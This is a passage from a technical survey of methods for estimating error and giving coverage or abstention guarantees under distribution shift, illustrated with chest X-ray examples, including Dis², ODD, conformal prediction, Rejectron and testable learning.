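ALine-D's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.1 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.3 on satellite images. On new ImageNet images they were off by 2.1 points, compared with 1.1 for ATC. A hospital with only one network can use copies saved during its training as the collection. Estimates made this way were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNet.

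The method gives some warning when its estimate may be unreliable. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, where accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement didn't either ($R^2=0.23$), so someone without labels could have seen that the estimate was doubtful. The estimate was off by 5.5 points, though ATC's was off by 11.9.

This warning can fail, because agreement depends only on the inputs. Suppose the new hospital receives the same kinds of film but its radiologists count a further condition as pneumonia. Agreement between networks doesn't change, so the points lie exactly on a line with slope 1, while the accuracy of every network falls. The two lines have been observed to match for neural networks on certain benchmarks. Baek and colleagues found that the slopes and intercepts did not match for other kinds of model, such as logistic regression and random forests, even where those models' accuracies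 followed a line.

### A nearly worst-case bound

The methods so far give a best guess of the error, but a hospital may prefer a limit that the error is unlikely to exceed. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) obtain such a limit in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* by looking for a plausible set of labels under which the classifier would do badly.

Let $D_P(f,g)$ and $D_Q(f,g)$ be the rates at which classifiers $f$ and $g$ disagree on training and deployment inputs, and define the disagreement discrepancy

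$$\Delta(f,g)=D_Q(f,g)-D_P(f,g).$$

If one true labelling rule $y^*$ applies in both places, then $R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta(f,y^*)$ for the 0-or-1 loss, because the error rate is just the rate of disagreement with $y^*$. We don't know $y^*$ on the deployment data. But nature didn't choose it to embarrass $f$, so a critic $g$ that someone trains for exactly that purpose should have a discrepancy at least as large. Under this assumption,

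$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\Delta(f,g).$$

The method, called Dis², computes the bound in four steps:

1. Freeze the network and use its representation, or the scores it gives to each label, as the input to a linear critic.
2. Train the critic to agree with the network on training data and disagree with it on deployment data.
3. Repeat this with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
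4. Add the network's held-out error to that discrepancy, plus an allowance for sampling error.

With $n_P$ held-out training examples, $n_Q$ deployment examples and a permitted failure probability of $\alpha$, the allowance is

$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{2n_Q}+\frac{2}{n_P}\Big)\log\frac1\alpha}.$$

Suppose a network has 5% error, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of training films and 17% of new ones. The bound is then 20% before the allowance. With 5,000 films from each hospital and $\alpha=0.01$, the allowance adds 4.8 points. With 68 films from the new hospital, the size of the smallest test sets in the experiments, it would add at least 18 points.

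This method is adversarial in that the critic is chosen after the classifier, but the critic must be a linear function of the representation. In the children's films example, an unrestricted adversary could always reverse every child's label. Dis² allows for this only if a linear critic can agree with the network on adults while disagreeing on children, in which case the bound is at least 40%. Otherwise, the method excludes the reversal as too contrived.

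Restricting the critic further tightens the bound but makes it more likely to fail. Rosenfeld and Garg found that using the network's output scores instead of its full representation gave tighter bounds that nearly always held. They also tried limiting the critic to the representation's main directions of variation. As they removed directions, the bounds tightened and eventually became invalid. A low-rank assumption about the labelling rule can therefore be too strong, as can one about the shift. A critic with too few directions usually took longer to learn to agree with the network on training data, so slow training gives some warning, without labels, that the bound may be invalid.

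### Discounting the overlap

Where training and deployment inputs overlap, the critic has to agree with the network on training examples and disagree with it on similar deployment examples. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that this makes the critic more pessimistic than necessary. They assume that the network's error in the overlap is no higher at deployment than in training.

ODD first trains a classifier to tell deployment examples from training examples. It then multiplies each deployment example's reward for disagreement by the estimated probability that the example comes from deployment. An example that could equally have come from either set gets a weight of about one half, and one that looks like training data gets a weight near zero. A network could tell the NIH and Mount Sinai films apart almost perfectly, so nearly every weight would be close to 1 and ODD would be much the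 same as Dis².

Mishra and Liu compared the methods on a range of image datasets and one set of online comments, with $\alpha=0.01$. The table gives their results for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods. "Held" is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted one.

| Method | Average gap from true error | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 9.9% |
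| ATC | 6.6 points | 28.6% |
| Dis², full representation | 28.4 points | 100% |
| Dis², output scores | 15.3 points | 98.9% |
| ODD, full representation | 25.4 points | 98.9% |
| ODD, output scores | 11.9 points | 93.4% |

An estimator that overestimated and underestimated error equally often would give a valid upper bound about half the time. ATC has the smallest gap in the table, but it usually underestimates the error. Rosenfeld and Garg found that this underestimation grew with the true error, so the earlier estimators were least reliable under the largest shifts. Mishra and Liu's method, ODD, reduces the average gap of Dis² by about three points, but when it uses output scores, its bound fails in 6.6% of cases, well above the 1% set by $\alpha$. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimates the overlap.

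Both bounds are much less reliable for networks trained to give training and deployment inputs similar representations. With output scores, Dis² held in 75% of such cases and ODD in 73%. If a critic has discrepancy $\Delta$, one can distinguish training from deployment inputs with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$ by checking whether the critic and the network agree. Domain-adversarial training penalises representations that make the inputs distinguishable, so it also makes every critic's discrepancy small, whether or not the network's predictions are right.

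### How the estimators compare

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests ten estimators, not including Dis² or ODD, on 29 datasets using 1,444 trained models. Many of these methods give only a score and not an error rate, so the paper measures the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies on each dataset. A correlation of 1 means the method ranks the models in exactly the right order, though its estimates of their accuracy could still be far off.

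ATC, agreement between networks, neighbourhood invariance and COTT did best overall. Neighbourhood invariance checks whether predictions stay the same on slightly altered copies of an input. COTT uses a thresholded transport distance to measure how far the predicted labels are from the label proportions in the held-out data. The table gives the four methods' rank correlations on some of the datasets.

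| Dataset | ATC | Invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Faces (CelebA), worst group | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

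Artificial corruptions are the easiest kind of shift to handle and the kind that earlier work tested most. None of the ten methods reached a correlation of 0.7 on iWildCam, CelebA or TerraInc, another set of wildlife photographs. On the chest X-rays, three of the four leading methods had strongly negative correlations, so a hospital that used any of those three to choose a model for the worst group would tend to pick a bad one.

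Yu and colleagues suggest that confident mistakes cause these failures. Networks trained on CelebA learn to associate blond hair with women, and then confidently label blond men as not blond. The estimators that Yu and colleagues tried worked well on a different dataset, where they treated each category as its own group and there was no such misleading correlation. The estimators also did well on NICO++, where the backgrounds of photographs change a lot. Yu and colleagues think this is because that shift mostly affects the inputs and not how labels depend on them.

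The transport methods have another weakness in medicine. The original version, COT, estimates error as the distance between predicted and held-out label proportions. It would therefore estimate an error rate of about 33% for a perfect, fully confident classifier moved from Mount Sinai to the NIH, because pneumonia is that much rarer there.

### Failures too rare to count

All these methods estimate ordinary error rates. Some mistakes are so harmful that even a very small probability matters, and a shift can make them much more common. If the density ratio of the inputs is at most $C$, then any set $A$ of inputs on which the model fails satisfies

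$$Q(A)\le C\,P(A).$$

With $C=1{,}000$, the probability of a failure can rise from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. A system that handles a million cases a year could then fail 100 times a year.

Ordinary testing can hardly establish such a small $P(A)$. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure probability is at most about $3/n$. Bounding it at one in ten million therefore takes about 30 million tests. After 10,000 successful tests, the bound is 0.03%, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives 30%, which is too weak to be useful.

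How much a shift raises the probability of a rare failure also depends on the shift's direction. Suppose the 100 features of the scanner example are normally distributed, and the model fails when they lie more than 5.2 standard deviations from the mean in one particular direction, which happens with probability one in ten million. A shift of length 2 straight towards the failure region raises this to about 7 in 10,000. A shift of the same length in a random direction typically moves the features by only 0.2 along the failure direction, which raises the probability to about 3 in ten million at most. If the shift stays in a subspace $U$ at right angles to the failure direction, the probability doesn't change.

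The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, studies how to estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by random sampling. Importance weighting can help if one draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure a small weight to correct for this. In the example with a threshold of 5.2, one would centre the samples on the threshold, so that about half of them fail. Some 600 samples are then enough to estimate the probability to within about 10%, which would take a billion samples from the original distribution.

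This works so well because we know where the failures are. For a neural network, we have to search for them, and the estimate will usually be too low if the search misses an important group. Another method, which needs no examples of failure, is to run the network on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations or output scores, and extrapolate to the rare case. If the score for a dangerous output averages 10 below the level needed to produce that output, with a standard deviation of 2, a normal distribution gives a probability of about 3 in ten million. But nobody has observed the tail, and a slightly different shape there could change the estimate by a large factor.

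Wu and Hilton (2024) compared both approaches for the Center in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often small transformer language models would rank a given rare token first on inputs from a specified distribution. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the rare token did better than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton also propose training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. An estimate by extrapolation could in principle count failures that nobody has found, whereas adversarial training can correct only the failures its search finds. The estimate applies only to the specified input distribution, so using it for a new hospital requires a bound such as $C$ on how far that hospital's inputs can differ.

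## Prediction sets and abstention under each model

Instead of a single label, a model can return a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, or it can abstain when it might be wrong. Guarantees for prediction sets, like those for error rates, depend on the shift set. Abstention makes some guarantees possible even when the inputs can change in any way.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any trained model into prediction sets. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, describe the usual version. For a coverage rate of 90%, it works as follows:

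1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training, say 999 films.
2. Give each film a score that is high when the model fits its label badly. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. For a numerical prediction, it can be the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. With $n$ films and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
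4. For a new film, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A film with a 95% probability of pneumonia gets the set {pneumonia}, while a film with a 60% probability gets both labels, so the doctor can see that the prediction is uncertain.

The guarantee requires the old and new films to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The score of the new film's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it is among the 900 smallest with probability 90%. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces large sets. If no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$.

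The 90% is an average over patients, so coverage could be 97.5% for four fifths of them and 60% for the rest. Gibbs and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee exactly 90% coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the data.

A shift can sharply reduce coverage. In the scanner example, suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5. The 90% interval is then the predicted severity plus or minus 0.82. A shift of length 2 in a random direction typically changes the prediction by 0.2, which lowers coverage to 87%. A shift of the same length along the predictor's weights lowers coverage to about 1%.

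### Calibrating for an adversary

The simplest adversarial repair limits how far the distribution of scores can move in total variation. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most 0.05, the event "the score is below the threshold" can lose at most 0.05 of its probability. It is therefore enough to calibrate at 95%:

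$$Q(S\le t)\;\ge\;P(S\le t)-0.05\;\ge\;0.95-0.05=0.90.$$

With 999 held-out films, this means taking the 950th smallest score instead of the 900th. In the scanner example, the interval widens from ±0.82 to ±0.98. The typical random shift moves the score distribution by only 0.04 in total variation, so the guarantee applies, and actual coverage is 93%. The shift along the weights moves it much further, and coverage is still only 2%. A total-variation budget of 0.1 or more would be useless here, because it would require calibrating at 100% and including every label.

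Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, extend this to divergence balls. They show that the worst-case threshold over such a ball is always an ordinary quantile of the training scores, at a higher level $\beta$ that depends only on the divergence, its budget and the target coverage. For the chi-squared divergence as defined earlier, $\beta$ solves

$$\beta-\sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}=1-\alpha.$$

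This is the earlier formula for the worst error rate, where an error now means that the prediction set misses the true label. If only the prevalence of pneumonia changes, by as much as it differs between Mount Sinai and the NIH, the divergence is 0.48, and keeping 90% coverage requires calibrating at 98.5%. A divergence budget of 1 requires calibrating at 99.2%. The guarantee allows changes in the labels as well as the inputs, because the score depends on both.

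When the shift exceeds the budget, coverage falls only gradually at first. If the hospital calibrates for a divergence of 0.48 and the true divergence is 1, coverage is still at least 86%, apart from sampling error. But without labels from the new site, nobody would notice that the budget was too small.

High levels also require a lot of held-out data. For the scanner shift along the weights, the divergence between the old and new scores is over four million. Only about two training patients in a billion would score above the required threshold, and no hospital has enough patients to estimate that threshold.

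Cauchois and colleagues choose the budget based on variation within the held-out data. They draw random directions in the feature space and, along each one, find the slice of examples with the lowest coverage among slices above a minimum size, such as a third of the data. They raise the threshold until the worst slice has the desired coverage for most directions, then calculate the corresponding budget. A faster version uses regression to find the one direction in which the scores rise most. All the slices come from the old hospital, so this procedure can't ensure that the budget is large enough for a new hospital.

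In tests on nine regression datasets, with the test data reweighted along its main direction of variation, ordinary conformal prediction often fell below its 95% coverage target, even under small shifts. With its allowance for shift fixed at 0.01, the robust method kept average coverage above 95% on five datasets where the ordinary method had fallen short. It didn't restore coverage on every dataset, and most of the remaining ones had shifted further.

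They also used the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets of Recht and colleagues. Ordinary conformal sets covered the true label for 88% of CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and 80% of ImageNet images, against a target of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage with all three ways of choosing the budget and were not much larger. This is encouraging because nobody designed the new test sets to resemble the slices that determined the budget.

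### Intervals for a known shift subspace

If the shift is low-rank and the designer knows $U$, ordinary conformal prediction can be enough. Deleting $U$ keeps the score distribution fixed, as it does the error rate, so calibrating at 90% gives 90% coverage however large the shift is.

The scanner example lets us compare interval sizes under the two models. The table gives the half-width needed for 90% coverage under the worst shift of length up to 2, assuming the features are normal too. The weights are the same as in the earlier comparison.

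| Weights | No shift | Shift inside $U$ | Shift in any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 2.05 | 2.64 |
| All shrunk to a fifth | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.69 |
| Shrunk only along $U$ | 1.24 | 1.33 | 2.41 |
| $U$ deleted | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.52 |
| None (always predict the average) | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

Widening the interval around the original predictor works poorly when the shift can be in any direction. The interval has to be ±2.64, while one that ignores the patient's features is only ±1.84. Changing the predictor's weights before building the interval narrows it to ±1.69, or to ±1.33 if the shift is certain to stay inside $U$. The ±1.33 interval requires knowing $U$, and its coverage can be as low as 44% if the shift leaves $U$.

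### Coverage under many reweightings at once

Low-rank shift can also take the form of a density ratio that depends on only a few features. Gibbs and colleagues give a guarantee for a version of this. The user chooses $k$ features $\Phi_1(x),\dots,\Phi_k(x)$, and the sets keep their coverage under every reweighting of the patients by a non-negative combination

$$f(x)=\beta_1\Phi_1(x)+\dots+\beta_k\Phi_k(x).$$

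For example, if the features are indicators for five age groups, this covers every possible change in the proportions of those groups. Conformal prediction with importance weights requires knowing or estimating the particular change.

The method replaces the single threshold with one that varies between patients:

1. Take a new film and a candidate label, and add their score to the held-out scores.
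2. Fit a threshold $g(x)$ that is a linear combination of the $k$ features. Each score above its threshold costs 0.9 per unit of distance, and each score below costs 0.1 per unit. The best $g$ minimises the total cost.
3. Include the label if its score is no higher than $g(x)$ for the new film.

With a constant as the only feature, the best threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores, and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. With more features, a small change of $g$ in the direction of any $f$ in the class can't lower the cost, which implies

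$$\frac1{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}f(X_i)\big(\mathbf 1\{S_i\le g(X_i)\}-0.9\big)=0,$$

apart from scores that lie exactly on the threshold. Here $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The equation says that 90% of the examples, weighted by $f$, fall below their threshold. The new film is exchangeable with the others, so its weighted coverage is also 90%.

The exception for scores exactly on the threshold creates some slack, which grows with $k$. Coverage is never below the target, but it can exceed it. For continuous scores, the excess is at most

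$$\frac{k}{n+1}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i f(X_i)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_P[f(X)]}.$$

For a group with share $p$ of the patients, coverage can exceed the 90% target by at most $k/((n+1)p)$, where $k$ is the number of groups and $n$ is the number of held-out films. With 999 held-out films and five groups of 20% each, coverage in every group is between 90% and 92.5%. With 20 overlapping groups of that size, the upper limit is 100%, so the sets could in principle contain every label. Randomising which borderline labels to include makes coverage exactly 90%.

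Even with randomisation, extra features can still lengthen the intervals. In a simulation by Gibbs and colleagues, the intervals became longer as features were added, although none of the features was related to the label. If $k$ exceeds the number of held-out examples, the unpenalised fit can pass through every score, and the set then contains every label. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty to cover very large classes of reweightings. Coverage is then no longer exactly 90%, but one can estimate it for any reweighting of interest. On data about crime in American communities, these estimates correctly showed that the intervals covered too few of the older communities.

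Their experiment with microscope images is close to the idea of a shift subspace. The task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments a group of cells had received. A network was trained on images from 37 laboratory experiments, and the images for calibration and testing came from another 14. Ordinary conformal sets had very uneven coverage across these 14. Gibbs and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's representation to predict which experiment an image came from, and used its output probabilities as the features. Coverage was then close to 90% in every experiment. Using the main directions of variation in the representation instead gave nearly the same result. But all 14 experiments contributed images to both calibration and testing, so this doesn't show what coverage would be in a new experiment.

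In *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features*, Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024) learn suitable features from the held-out data. They report better coverage and smaller prediction sets than earlier methods on four datasets.

The guarantee has two limits that matter for the hospital examples. First, it covers only ratios that are linear in the chosen features. If normally distributed features shift by a fixed vector, the ratio is exponential, so the user would have to include that exponential as a feature. Second, the guarantee assumes covariate shift. The scanner changes which severity goes with a given representation, so no reweighting of the old patients can reproduce its effect, and the method does not detect the problem.

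### Refusing single inputs

None of the guarantees so far covers a deployment distribution that can be anything at all. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, make this possible by letting the classifier refuse some inputs. They assume that one rule from a known class labels the inputs both before and after the shift. Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives labelled training films and a batch of unlabelled films from deployment:

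1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled films.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on all the training films but disagrees with it on many of the deployment films not yet refused.
3. If there is one, refuse every input on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when no such classifier disagrees on more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of the deployment films.

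This limits the errors because the true rule is itself a candidate in step 2. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training films, so if $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the accepted films, the search would not have stopped. Dis² trains its critic for the same purpose, but uses it to bound the error rate rather than to decide which films to refuse.

In the children's films example, if the class contains a classifier that agrees with $h$ on films for adults and gives the opposite label on children's films, Rejectron abstains on the children's films, which are 40% of the total. If no classifier in the class differs from $h$ on many children's films, $h$ must be right about most of them.

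Let $d$ here be the VC dimension of the class. With $n$ films of each kind and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the share of deployment films that the classifier accepts and gets wrong is at most $2\varepsilon^*$, and it refuses at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of films like those in training, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

A linear classifier on 15 features has $d=16$. With $\delta=0.01$ and 100,000 films of each kind, the guarantee limits errors to 25% and refusals to 13%. With ten million of each, the limits fall to 2.9% and 1.5%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that errors and refusals together can't in general shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas ordinary learning without shift achieves an error rate of roughly $d/n$.

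The error guarantee is for mistakes as a share of all films, not of those the classifier accepts. If the classifier refuses 90% of the new films, an overall error rate of 2.9% could mean that 29% of its answers are wrong.

No fixed limit on refusals at deployment is possible, because refusing every input is sometimes right. The deployment refusal rate is at most the training refusal rate plus the total variation distance between the training and deployment inputs. The NIH and Mount Sinai films are easy to tell apart, so that distance is close to 1, and the classifier could refuse nearly every film without exceeding the bound. A more useful bound applies to inputs that are at most $\Lambda$ times as common at deployment as in training. Refusals of these inputs contribute at most $\Lambda$ times the training refusal rate to the deployment refusal rate.

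Rejectron needs the whole batch before it can decide what to refuse. Seeing the whole batch also makes it safe against an adversary who finds one film that $h$ gets wrong and submits it a thousand times. Rejectron can detect the cluster of copies, all of which a refusal rule fixed in advance could accept. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simpler variant, which doesn't use labels to decide what to refuse, on handwritten letters, with training data that contained only lower-case ones. The variant mostly refused capitals in one test and misclassified letters that an adversary had repeated in another, and it was highly accurate on the letters it accepted.

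Each round requires finding the best classifier in the class for a specially constructed dataset, and there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The method is practical only for classes where this search is feasible, and training a deep network is not guaranteed to find the best classifier.

The assumption about labels is the weak point because the algorithm, like agreement between networks, can't detect a change in what radiologists count as pneumonia. Even a small amount of noise can lead to many more errors and refusals. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of $\eta$ in both places, errors and refusals together can't in general be kept below the order of $\sqrt\eta$, which is 10% for $\eta=1\%$. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that refusals may fall mostly on groups underrepresented in the training data, and recommend collecting more varied data in such cases.

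### Refusing a whole sample

Testable learning accepts or refuses the deployment sample as a whole, unlike Rejectron. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* gives efficient algorithms for halfspaces (classifiers with a flat boundary), intersections of halfspaces, and decision trees when the training inputs are normally distributed or are random strings of $+1$ and $-1$. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict a number.

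Let $L_P$ and $L_Q$ be the root-mean-square errors in training and deployment, and let $\|h-f\|_P$ and $\|h-f\|_Q$ be the root-mean-square differences between two predictors. Let $f^*$ be the network in the class for which $L_P(f^*)+L_Q(f^*)$ is smallest, and call that sum $\lambda$. Then

$$L_Q(h)\le L_Q(f^*)+\|h-f^*\|_Q,\qquad \|h-f^*\|_P\le L_P(h)+L_P(f^*).$$

If a test shows that predictors which are close in training are also close at deployment, we can replace $\|h-f^*\|_Q$ by $\|h-f^*\|_P$ at the cost of a small error $\varepsilon$. Adding the two inequalities then gives

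$$L_Q(h)\le L_P(h)+\lambda+\varepsilon.$$

Nobody knows $f^*$, so the test has to work for every candidate. For linear predictors, it is enough to check that the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ gives nearly the same mean square in every direction for both samples. For networks, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use polynomials that approximate the network. If the inputs are bounded, they compare matrices like these for a set of features built from both samples. If the inputs are unbounded, they also check that the deployment sample's moments (averages of products of features) match those of the training distribution. This rules out deployment samples with too many extreme inputs, on which the polynomial might approximate the network badly.

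The number of directions that the network uses affects the cost. Each neuron in the first layer receives one weighted sum of the inputs, so a network with $k$ such neurons depends on at most $k$ directions. For unbounded inputs with light tails, the running time for a sigmoid network with one hidden layer is

$$d^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k\log(M/\varepsilon))},$$

where $d$ is again the number of features and $M$ limits the size of the labels. The algorithm is therefore practical, if at all, only for small $k$. With 15 features there are about 3,900 moments up to the fourth degree, and with 100 features about 4.6 million. For bounded inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues need only polynomial time for the same kind of network, given some further conditions on the training inputs and the size of the weights.

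As in the work of Aaronson and colleagues, the restriction to $k$ directions applies to the predictor, not the shift. Deployment inputs can move in any direction, and the test checks every direction because the learner isn't given the ones that matter. In the scanner example, a shift of length 2 raises the mean square along its own direction from 1 to 5, so a linear version of the test fails, even if the shift is at right angles to the weights and does no harm. Acceptance is guaranteed only when the two input distributions are identical, so a hospital with a new scanner might get no predictor.

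If only the labelling changes, the test passes even though the error rises. The bound still holds because $\lambda$ rises too, but nobody can detect the rise in $\lambda$ without labels from the new hospital.

### Predictions that must be correct

In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) give a guarantee for each individual prediction. They consider every classifier in the class that fits the training data perfectly. If the true rule belongs to the class, it is one of these classifiers, so when they all agree on an input, their answer is correct wherever the input came from. On any other input, at least two of them disagree, and either could be the true rule. No learner can guarantee a correct answer there, so the region of agreement is the largest on which the guarantee can hold.

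For example, suppose a single number measures how cloudy a lung looks. All the healthy training films are at 3.0 or below, and the films with pneumonia lie between 3.4 and 6.0. If the true rule is a threshold, it must be somewhere between 3.0 and 3.4. The learner abstains on films in that gap and is certain about all others. The abstention rate at a new hospital is the share of its films that fall in the gap.

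The learner can also report a reliability radius, which for a film at 2.5 is 0.5, its distance from the gap. If an adversary moved the film there from less than 0.5 away, the answer "healthy" is still right for the original film. The certificates for single inputs described earlier guarantee only that a prediction stays the same, so a classifier that calls everyone healthy would get a perfect certificate. Balcan and colleagues also guarantee that the prediction is correct. The adversary can still cause refusals, for example by moving a film from 2.8 to 3.1.

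Unlike Rejectron, this method needs no films from the new hospital in advance. To decide whether to abstain on a film, one can train twice, once with the film labelled healthy and once with it labelled pneumonia, and abstain if both models fit all the data. How often the method abstains depends heavily on how flexible the model class is. A deep network that can fit any labels would fit the data both ways for almost every new film, so the method would almost always abstain. For simpler classes, the region of agreement, where only one label fits, can be large. Balcan and colleagues bound its share of the deployment distribution for linear classifiers when the training and deployment distributions are both log-concave, a family that includes the normal distributions.

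Whether a prediction counts as certain depends on the choice of class. With threshold rules, a film at 9.0 counts as certain pneumonia, although no training film was above 6.0. If the class also includes rules that label a film diseased only within some interval, the upper end of that interval could be anywhere above 6.0, so the learner abstains on the film at 9.0. Both classes fit the training data perfectly, so the learner can't tell from the data if the smaller one is wrong. It can detect a violated assumption only if no classifier in the class fits the training data, as when a film at 5.0 is recorded as healthy.
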